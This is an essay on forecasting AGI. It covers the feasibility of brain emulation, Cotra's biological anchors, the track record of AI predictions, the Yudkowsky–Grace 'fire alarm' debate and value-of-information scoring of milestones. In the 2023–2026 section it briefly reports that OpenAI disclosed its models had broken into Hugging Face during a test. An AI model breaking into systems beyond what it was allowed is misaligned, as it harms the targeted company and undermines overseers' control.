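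The two human-scale models are mainly tests of computing. The larger, the Digital Twin Brain, has as many neurons as a person but only about 560 synapses per neuron, while real mammalian neurons usually have thousands. Its builders used several kinds of brain scan to estimate how many neurons each small block of tissue contains and how strongly the blocks connect. They then adjusted the model until it matched scans of people looking at pictures.

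After this fitting, its signals correlated with the real ones at 0.75 across the cortex. The builders also trained it to predict how people would rate emotional pictures, and its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at about 0.66. That is the closest any human-scale model in the survey comes to behaviour, but nobody can hold a conversation with it or teach it anything.

### Fitting a brain into one GPU

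One modern GPU may already be fast enough to do the brain's tasks, but probably not to simulate the brain neuron by neuron. Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second would probably be enough to do what the brain does, by whatever method. A Blackwell Ultra performs around 10^15 to 10^16, depending on numerical precision. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating every neuron would take 10^18 operations a second, at least a hundred times what the GPU can do.

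Memory is a more serious obstacle. A human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. At one byte each, they would take up 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or roughly 350 to 3,500 times the GPU's memory. One byte is a low estimate, because it can store a synapse's strength but not which two neurons it connects.

Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes for each mouse neuron, including its connections. At that rate, 86 billion human neurons would need about 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes, which is the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. A mouse brain would need one to two terabytes. One Blackwell Ultra could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain but doesn't have enough memory to store it.

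A synapse might store much less than a byte of useful information. One study that Sandberg and Bostrom cite estimated a quarter of a bit for a type of neuron in the cerebellum. If that were true of every synapse, 10^14 synapses would hold about three terabytes. This is still eleven times what the GPU can hold, even if storing the wiring took no space.

The GPU also has to read the synapses from memory fast enough. If the average neuron fires once a second and the program reads a synapse only when the neuron that sends signals through it fires, the GPU would have to read 100 to 1,000 terabytes a second. Nvidia's specification for the Blackwell Ultra is 8 terabytes a second, so the emulation would run 12 to 125 times slower than a human brain even if the memory were large enough. The neuroscientist John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 workshop, estimated that a model that updates every synapse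 a hundred times a second would need 256,000 terabytes a second.

Someone could get around the memory limit by storing the synapses on disks and accepting a much lower speed. If the disks supplied 10 gigabytes a second, reading the 100 terabytes needed for one second of thought would take almost three hours. A day of thinking would take 27 years. A forecaster who uses this milestone should specify that the model fits in the GPU's own memory and runs at about human speed. Otherwise, a simulation too slow for any practical use could meet it.

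### What a one-GPU emulation would reveal

Levels 3 to 6 are too big for one GPU. A level 2 model would fit easily, but its builders would have to know what each brain region computes. Anyone who ran a real emulation on one GPU would therefore have found a far more compact description of what the brain does than a list of its neurons and synapses. They would have had to understand a good part of intelligence to find it, so emulation would no longer be a way to reach human-level AI without that understanding. They could probably use the same knowledge to build an AI system without scanning anyone's brain.

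The brain's abilities could conceivably be compressed this much. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that people learn about two bits a second while awake. That adds up to around 1.5 billion bits over a lifetime, and one GPU could store more than a thousand such lifetimes. But the estimate covers only what people can be shown to remember, and leaves out the machinery that lets them see, move and reason.

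Language models are more direct evidence. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the five-minute Turing test, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At half a byte each, they take up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on one Blackwell Ultra. One GPU can therefore already hold a model that passes for an adult in a short conversation, although the model can't learn a job as an adult does.

A one-GPU emulation would also mean there is a large hardware overhang, with far more computing power already available than the new method needs. The Digital Twin Brain used 14,012 GPUs, which would be enough to run 14,012 people at once. AGI would arrive in large numbers without anyone having to build new factories or data centres first. At a few dollars an hour per GPU, it would cost less than almost any professional.

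A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that there is already a hardware overhang, meaning that existing computers could run much more capable AI than they do now. He points out that programs could make long plans on 1970s mainframes, so he doubts that AI agents need vastly more computing power to plan for weeks instead of minutes. Those early programs planned in simple worlds with fixed rules, so they are weak evidence about ordinary work. A working emulation of a human brain on one GPU would prove that the overhang exists.

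### Forecasts based on the brain's computing power

Forecasters have also used the brain as a reference point for AI that isn't a copy of it. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the best-known example, a method called biological anchors. She estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, then projected when developers could afford it. She counted better algorithms as extra computation because they let developers do more with the same chips.

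Nobody knew how much training would be needed, so Cotra took a weighted average of several biological comparisons. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied by how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another used the total computation of every animal brain in evolutionary history. She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten.

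Yudkowsky rejected the method in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He didn't believe that the amount of computation in a brain or in evolution shows how much a machine needs. He also expected researchers to discover new techniques that would make the calculation irrelevant and bring AGI sooner. If existing techniques were going to take until the 2050s, he thought somebody would probably find a better one first.

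In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened. She was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her large mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI measured about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computation to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

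Small differences in yearly growth compound over time. Alexander says the forecast involves an increase of about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Starting in 2020, that increase would take until about 2042 at the slower rate and about 2032 at the faster one.

Cotra had based her figure mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. Later research found that progress can be ten times faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's 2023 revision of the model, its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030.

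Alexander's review also gives the critics some credit. Alexander thinks the change of method that Yudkowsky predicted hasn't happened, but that his conclusion that the 2050s were too late now looks right. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers. He was mostly worried about the falling price of computing, and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain growth rates.

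One of Alexander's readers offers a less flattering explanation. The reader suggests that social pressure had more or less decided the answer in advance, and that Cotra would have adjusted another number if the one for algorithms had been right. Alexander replies that she used the only suitable study she had, which left her little room to choose. The reader answers that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes, and a simple increase in algorithmic progress wasn't among them. So she had other ways to get an earlier date. This shows that the method left a lot to judgment, though it doesn't prove that she was biased.

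The corrected date of 2030 is still untested. Alexander observes that it matches what people in the field now expect, but they could be wrong. His stronger evidence is that someone could measure the inputs, find the bad one and replace it.

A one-GPU emulation would be an extreme case of the improvement in algorithms that Cotra underestimated. It would also make most of her calculation unnecessary, because biological anchors estimate the compute needed to train a system from scratch, and an emulation would copy a brain that has already learned from experience.

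### Three updates

As before, the starting forecast is a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, an event counts only if it happens by the end of 2029, and the probabilities are judgments.

| Event | Chance if AGI comes by 2039 | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Forecast after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brain-sized network without behaviour runs on one GPU | 60% | 55% | 1.1 | 21% |
| A human emulation that thinks and acts runs on a supercomputer | 0.2% | 0.01% | 20 | 83% |
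| The same emulation runs on one GPU at human speed | 0.02% | 0.0002% | 100 | 96% |

Simulating a brain-sized network that produces no behaviour is hardly evidence that AGI is near. With Izhikevich's shortcut, someone could probably run one on a single GPU now if they were willing to wait for a slow simulation. Whether anyone does so by 2029 depends mostly on whether they think it is worth the effort.

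The chances of a real emulation soon are tiny because so much work remains. Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 was detailed enough. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) later found a significant chance of success before 2064, provided emulation is possible at all. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* similarly estimates a few decades.

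Even for animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* says only that emulations could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the 0.2% comes from futures in which AI systems soon take over much of the neuroscience, and AGI is probably near in those futures too.

An emulation on a supercomputer would show that a machine can have a human mind, but it might be far too expensive to count as AGI. Suppose it needed the same hardware as the Digital Twin Brain and ran 65 times slower than real time. If each GPU cost $2 an hour, an hour of the emulated person's work would cost about $1.8 million. An emulation that replaced a professional who costs $100 an hour could cost at most $500 an hour under the Forecasting Research Institute's fivefold price limit, so it would have to become about 3,600 times cheaper.

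The trends in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap would make computing 37 to 500 times cheaper in ten years, so software would also have to become 7 to 100 times more efficient. That seems achievable for researchers who have a working mind to study and simplify, but it isn't certain. An emulation would also probably need more detail than the Digital Twin Brain has, which could require much more computing. Someone who gives these problems more weight could raise the 0.01% to 0.04%, which would lower the ratio to 5 and the forecast to 56%.

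An emulation on one GPU would already be cheap and fast. An emulation of an average person would not meet the 90th-percentile standard, but its owners could scan talented people or train thousands of copies in different occupations. Probably only a ban, or a refusal by the emulated people to work, would delay AGI for another ten years.

News of such an emulation should cause a much smaller update. Companies and journalists already use "brain simulation" loosely, so there might be a 5% chance by 2029 of a widely believed but mistaken report, whether or not AGI is near. A mistaken report would be hundreds of times more likely than a true one, so the headline alone would leave the forecast at 20%. Careful checking would have to reduce the chance of a mistake to about 1 in 100,000 before the news could raise the forecast to 81%. The most convincing check would be to give the emulation unfamiliar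 work for several months. That would measure its abilities directly, and whether they came from a brain would hardly matter to a forecast of AGI.

If no human emulation appears by the end of 2029, the forecast stays at 20%, because almost nobody expected one so soon.

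## How forecasts moved when earlier milestones were passed

A forecaster who followed Bayes' rule would change their predicted dates after a milestone only if it came earlier or later than they expected. People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so there is a long record of forecasts to compare with this standard.

### How good past predictions were

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, for instance by taking the midpoint when someone gave a range.

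Expert predictions often differed by fifty years. Predictions most often put AI 16 to 25 years away, including 21 of the 62 from experts and 13 of the 33 from non-experts. The fifteen predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise in AI helped anyone predict when it would arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala found evidence against the popular theory that researchers predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

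The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, because the published data had no column recording who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) traced the 62 "experts" to a column about how each person had reached their date. The entry "expert authority" in that column seems to have meant that the date came from an expert's unexplained intuition. A researcher who gave reasons would therefore have been counted as a non-expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the mistake.

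Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the kind of person who had made them.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups now look different. People working on AGI resemble futurists more than they resemble other AI researchers, perhaps because someone who thinks AGI is close is more likely to work on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies this as one of two plausible biases towards early dates, the other being that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It concludes that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but may still be fairly informative.

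Two years before Grace's correction, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated the claim that experts are unreliable on AI dates. Even without the spreadsheet, there is good reason to expect poor forecasts. Experts do best at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on. Someone who predicts AGI in twenty years gets no such feedback unless they also predict something sooner, such as next year's test results, which gives them at least a little.

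### When a machine passes the test

AI researchers have long complained that people stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the usual example. In 1979, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching around 200 million positions a second.

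It was then reasonable for people to decide that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought, because they knew how the machine had won and its method was clearly of little use for most other tasks. The same kind of reassessment is reasonable for any test that turns out to have a shortcut.

The Winograd schemas are questions that their designers expected a machine would need common sense to answer well. A typical one is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?" Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. In a 2016 competition, the best program got 58% right, when guessing would give about 50%. By the end of 2019, language models were getting about 90%.

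That same year, researchers published WinoGrande, a larger set that left out questions a model could answer from word associations alone. The best models scored no more than 79% on it, while people scored 94%, so shortcuts probably explained part of the earlier success. But GPT-4 later scored nearly 88% on WinoGrande, and critics could no longer dismiss the result by pointing to those shortcuts.

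A fair critic can describe the shortcut the system used and predict that the system will fail when someone removes it. It is unfair to argue only that the task can't have needed intelligence, since a machine has done it. That argument would apply to any achievement, so no evidence could change the critic's forecast. Even a fair critic should learn from being wrong about a test. Someone who chose three signs of approaching AGI and found that all three had shortcuts should be less confident in the fourth.

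Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should expect this kind of disappointment because people misjudge how hard tasks are, and the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. He also considers how a machine succeeded. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, changed his mind more than Deep Blue did because it used fairly general learning techniques that DeepMind had applied to one game.

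### Forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Metaculus updates its medians continuously, so they can be matched to events. According to 80,000 Hours' review, its forecasters put AGI about fifty years away in 2020. In the spring of 2022, Google, OpenAI and DeepMind announced several unusually capable models, and the median for "weakly general AI" fell by more than a decade within a few months, before ChatGPT came out that November. The median for the harder question was 2031 by December 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026. The great majority of the change therefore came before the recent jump in test scores. Forecasters who already expected language models to keep improving had less reason to change their forecasts when the models did improve.

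AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the year by which the typical respondent thought this had a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
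| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 appeared during that time. It then moved twelve years earlier in about a year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The latest answer, 18 years away, falls in the same 16-to-25-year range as many of the old predictions. But the date has moved 19 years earlier in total, whereas it would have moved a year later every year if researchers were simply saying "about twenty years" out of habit.

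Part of the jump may come from a change in whom AI Impacts surveyed. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions stayed almost the same, but the organisers drew the sample from six publication venues in 2023, up from two in 2022. The 2024 survey also used six. About 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied, and the final analysis covered 1,580 respondents. Its organisers think it probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who now publish less of their work.

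The wording of the question matters even more. In the 2024 survey, the median date by which every occupation could be automated was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupations would be left, so the two answers can't both be well considered. Before answering the occupations question, respondents had to give dates for several particular jobs, including one they expected machines to take over very late. This may have pushed their final answer back, which would explain some of the gap.

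*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such wording effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. However, the occupations date moved in the same direction, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The surveys are therefore decent evidence that researchers now expect AGI sooner, but poor evidence of the year it will arrive.

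The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. The group published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In December 2025 it released a new model that put full automation of coding several years later, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all of the coding. By November 2026 the group had moved its dates earlier again, after METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration. Both changes came from a revised assumption or a new measurement of the pace of research, not from a chatbot passing a test meant for people.

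### Why one median moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, AI systems improved quickly on most benchmarks, yet Metaculus's median forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later, to August 2028. The forecasters don't give a shared reason, so any explanation is partly a guess.

The most likely explanation is that the new scores had little to do with the remaining conditions, mainly *Montezuma's Revenge* and a formal conversation test, so even better results in mathematics did not bring those conditions closer to being met. AI companies also have little commercial reason to run all the tests on a single system and announce the result. A forecaster could become more optimistic about AI in general and still doubt that anyone would do this soon.

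The passing of time also pushes the date back. Suppose that in August 2025 a forecaster thought success was equally likely in every coming month and had an even chance of happening within two years, which put the median at August 2027. If July 2026 arrived without a success and the monthly chance was unchanged, the chance of success within the next two years would still be even, so the median would now be July 2028. The median would have stayed at August 2027 only if the forecaster had found good news about the remaining conditions.

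Someone who saw only the Metaculus median might have concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than forecasters had hoped. The scores show otherwise.

### Whether forecasters expected too little

The Forecasting Research Institute also asks about events only a few years away, so some of its forecasts can already be checked. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI results that the institute later scored, including the Olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

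The experts did better than the superforecasters here, so knowledge of the field seems to have helped. But both groups expected much slower progress than occurred. In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its current panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

This is a good reason to suspect that the panel's median of 2050 is too late, but it doesn't show by how much. The same general improvement in language models probably produced all four results, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent mistakes would be. All four were also test scores, and Naam's figures suggest that AI has improved more slowly at real research work than on tests.

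The panel's members also knew about the Olympiad result when they gave their dates, so the surprise alone is no reason to raise their 20% chance of AGI by 2039. A forecaster might still raise it if they think people who have underestimated progress before will probably do so again. If that pattern were twice as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2039 as in one where it doesn't, the 20% would become 33%.

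### The argument that no milestone will settle it

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event before AGI itself will make everyone agree that AGI is near. He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which they let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

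In Yudkowsky's interpretation, nobody wanted to look frightened, so each student tried to seem calm while watching the others, who were doing the same. He thinks a fire alarm helps mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody looks foolish for going outside. The alarm has this effect even though he considers it weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door.

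Yudkowsky argued that AI milestones will always be ambiguous evidence that AGI is near. Someone can always say that the latest task was easier than people had thought, and nobody has seen many civilisations develop AI and learned which achievements come ten years before AGI. Major inventions have surprised even the people who made them. By his account, Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran the first one in 1942.

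He added that progress depends on the best-informed people in a field, while most forecasts come from people with average knowledge. A researcher who can't see how to build AGI will feel that it is decades away, even if another group is about to finish it. Sudden improvements make forecasting harder still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

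*The Lemoine Effect*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a warning might also fail because the most easily alarmed person raises it first, when it is still wrong. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. After such ridicule, others find it harder to raise the same question about a better system. A false report of a childlike learner or a brain emulation could do similar damage to a later, true one.

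### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, whose organisation runs the surveys of AI researchers, accepted in her reply to this argument that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react to danger (Grace, 2021). But she doubted that people need a single dramatic signal to overcome that fear, or that fire alarms provide one. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another video, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do.

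Grace thinks that when fire alarms do work, they work for more ordinary reasons. They wake people, they make an unbearable noise, and in a school or dormitory someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays inside. An alarm also gives a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgment. Weaker evidence can give some of the same help. It is easier to raise a worry about AI by mentioning a striking new model than by saying that AI seems frightening, even if only a few people find the model convincing.

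Grace expects concern to build through conversation, as when one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third goes to look. She gives historical examples in which people acted without a moment of universal agreement. The Asilomar conference on the risks of recombinant DNA followed worry that began with a few scientists and grew gradually, and other scientists objected until the end. Several countries banned ozone-depleting chemicals after a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate.

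Grace therefore thought people should keep reading the evidence as it comes in, while allowing for everyone around them trying to look relaxed. Yudkowsky had wanted them to act immediately because they would never feel certain.

### What happened from 2023 to 2026

Yudkowsky's main prediction has held so far. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, while 52.4% thought reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but the researchers in it disagreed widely. The best-known forecasts still differ by more than twenty years.

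Some of this disagreement is between the insiders and outsiders he described. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. Company researchers may know about progress that outsiders haven't seen. They may also have joined because they already believed that AI would advance quickly, as the older predictions by AGI researchers suggest.

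Grace was right that opinion would keep moving anyway. The surveyed researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In 2017, Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major AI groups to be writing articles against such worries even when AGI was almost finished. But by September 2026, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, OpenAI's head, Altman, had told his staff that he was open to slowing down, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly called for slower development.

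Those statements came soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In the same month, an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives" (Chivers, 2026). Grace had suggested that a public warning from someone like Stephen Hawking would work more like a fire alarm than a technical result such as AlphaGo's would, because a respected person takes responsibility for the judgment. The calls from company leaders fit that description fairly well, but they didn't produce agreement about dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 might also want slower development if today's systems are already breaking into companies.

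Yudkowsky could reply that he had allowed for some movement. He wrote that shortly before the end, even people who considered themselves sober might start saying that AGI was 15 years away, and the researchers' latest median was 18. But he also assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be AGI, and chatbots now seem smart in conversation without meeting most definitions of AGI. Like Hofstadter with chess, he seems to have overestimated what conversation required.

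The lack of universal agreement is weak evidence for choosing between the two of them, because Grace didn't expect universal agreement either. The changes in opinion since 2023 are better evidence, and they support her view that opinion shifts gradually. Whether it is shifting fast enough is a separate question, and she admitted that the usual process didn't look obviously adequate.

Grace also pointed out that fire alarms exist because people built them. They decided in advance how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rang. Forecasters could likewise commit themselves before a result comes in. Yudkowsky once questioned a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that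 could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said that no program would reach 80 or 90% on the Winograd schemas. The Winograd prediction seems to have held for two years, but language models reached about 90% roughly a year after the deadline.

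## Which milestones forecasters expect to learn from

A forecaster who hopes to learn about AGI's arrival should choose events whose outcomes are uncertain, whereas Yudkowsky's panellists had to name something they felt sure wouldn't happen soon. Value of information is the amount of uncertainty that a forecaster expects to lose by finding out whether an event happens. It depends on both how likely the event is and how much it would change the forecast. The likelihood ratio isn't enough for choosing events because it leaves out how likely they are.

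### Calculating the value of information

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which information theorists count in bits. For a yes-or-no question to which a forecaster gives probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest at 50%, where it equals 1 bit, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If q is the chance that the milestone happens, then

value of information = H(forecast now) − q × H(forecast if it happens) − (1 − q) × H(forecast if it doesn't)

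Learning the answer to the main question itself would remove all of H(forecast now), the most anyone could learn. Dividing by that amount gives the percentage of the maximum, which allows comparisons between people with very different starting forecasts. Someone at 30% has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, while someone at 0.25% has about 0.025.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and is considering two milestones. One is plausible and would be good evidence, while the other is extremely unlikely but would almost settle the question.

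| | Plausible milestone | Rare milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 20% | 0.1% |
| Forecast if it happens | 70% | 99% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 20% | 29.9% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.4 | 231 |
| Uncertainty removed, on average | 14% | 0.2% |

The forecasts if a milestone doesn't happen follow from the rule that possible future forecasts must average out to the present one. The rare milestone has a likelihood ratio more than forty times larger, yet the forecaster expects to learn about eighty times less from waiting for it, because in 999 cases out of 1,000 it won't happen and the forecast will barely change.

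A forecast of 70% has the same entropy as one of 30%. Entropy therefore doesn't fall if the plausible milestone happens, and all of the expected reduction comes from the cases in which it doesn't happen and the forecast drops to 20%. That seems odd, since a jump from 30% to 70% is obviously informative. The Kullback–Leibler divergence instead measures the size of the change. It is 0.49 bits if the milestone happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.13 bits, the same as the expected fall in entropy.

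The score also depends on the question being forecast. In the earlier example with three periods, learning whether the milestone was reached removes about 12% of the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives by 2030. It removes only 8% of the uncertainty about which of the three periods AGI arrives in, because it is less helpful for distinguishing between the two later periods.

### Scores for the three kinds of milestone

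The same calculation works for the chatbots, child-level systems and brain simulations in the earlier sections. The table uses the chances given there, with a starting forecast of 20% for AGI by 2039 and an end-of-2029 deadline for each event.

| Event | Chance of happening | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A system does whatever an adult can do at a keyboard | 7% | 83% | 15% | 15% |
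| A system matches adults on all ten abilities | 18% | 56% | 12% | 15% |
| A system learns like a child for two years | 6% | 71% | 17% | 7% |
| A computer passes the Kurzweil–Kapor test | 54% | 26% | 13% | 3% |
| A system with fixed training matches an eight-year-old | 78% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| A brain-sized network without behaviour runs on one GPU | 56% | 21% | 18% | 0.2% |
| A human emulation runs on a supercomputer | 0.05% | 83% | 20% | 0.09% |
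| A human emulation runs on one GPU at human speed | 0.004% | 96% | 20% | 0.01% |

The one-GPU emulation would change the forecast most if it happened, but it is the least useful event to wait for because it is so unlikely. Even if it were ten times as likely, a forecaster could expect it to remove only about 0.1% of the uncertainty. A forecaster can expect to learn slightly more from the brain-sized network that does nothing, because there is real doubt about whether anybody will build it.

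Adult scores on all ten abilities would be much weaker evidence than adult keyboard work, but forecasters expect to learn as much from them. This is because they are more than twice as likely to appear by 2029, and their failure to appear would lower the forecast more. The two milestones' values can't be added together to make 30%, because the events overlap.

These figures are only as reliable as the judgments used to calculate them. If the chance of adult keyboard work in worlds without AGI by 2039 were 5% instead of 1.5%, that milestone's score would fall from 15% to 9%. But almost no reasonable change to the judgments would close the gap between 15% and 0.01%.

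A low score is a reason not to spend money or attention watching for a milestone, but not a reason to ignore it if it happens. Forecasters would hear about a working human brain emulation without a monitoring programme.

### What forecasters said they would learn from

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to make these estimates for a different outcome, human extinction caused by AI before 2100. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each.

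The interviewees first gave their probability of extinction. Then, usually for each of two or three successive dates, they named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by that date and would raise that probability a lot. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how the chance of the final outcome depends on whether each event happens. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions, most of them with exact criteria. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000.

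Eight superforecasters rated the questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these ratings and some from colleagues to choose a smaller set, which the superforecasters rated again, spending around 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts rated a random selection. The study included popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold for comparison.

The table shows some of the average scores, as percentages of the maximum.

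| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally, and the world's response barely reduces the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and, by expert judgment, safely aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
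| Kurzweil wins his bet with Kapor | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Brain emulation is the first route to human-level AI | 0.23% | not asked |
| By 2040, a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students in a two-hour exam ("human–machine parity") | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet scored badly even though its result was very uncertain. On average, the superforecasters gave Kurzweil a 43% chance of winning and the experts gave him 57%, but neither group thought a win would change the risk of extinction much. The bet has the opposite problem from a one-GPU emulation.

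The emulation question is about which route to human-level AI succeeds first, so its low score doesn't show what the superforecasters would conclude from a working emulation.

The two groups disagreed about how informative parity would be. The superforecasters thought it about as likely as not and, on average, wouldn't have changed their estimate of extinction if it happened. The four experts who rated it thought it would make extinction about 1.4 times as likely, and it was their third most informative question out of thirteen. The 0.14% is therefore not evidence that forecasters in general consider human-level AI uninformative.

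Questions from the interviews that would resolve by 2030 scored nine times higher on average than popular questions from forecasting sites with similar resolution dates. This suggests that asking people what would change their minds is a good way to find useful questions, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because users of forecasting sites usually pick questions that interest them for their own sake, and many of those have little to do with extinction. One, about whether a language model would beat a top chess player, scored 0.00%.

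### How far to trust the scores

The study's largest limitation for forecasting AGI is that it asked about extinction. A person can be nearly certain that AGI will arrive this century and still think that it won't kill everyone. An impressive chatbot could change their expected date for AGI by twenty years but hardly change their estimate of extinction. The superforecasters seem to have held roughly this view. All eight also took part in another of the institute's studies, where the median member of their group gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. So the bet could be much more informative about AGI by 2035 than its 0.27% suggests.

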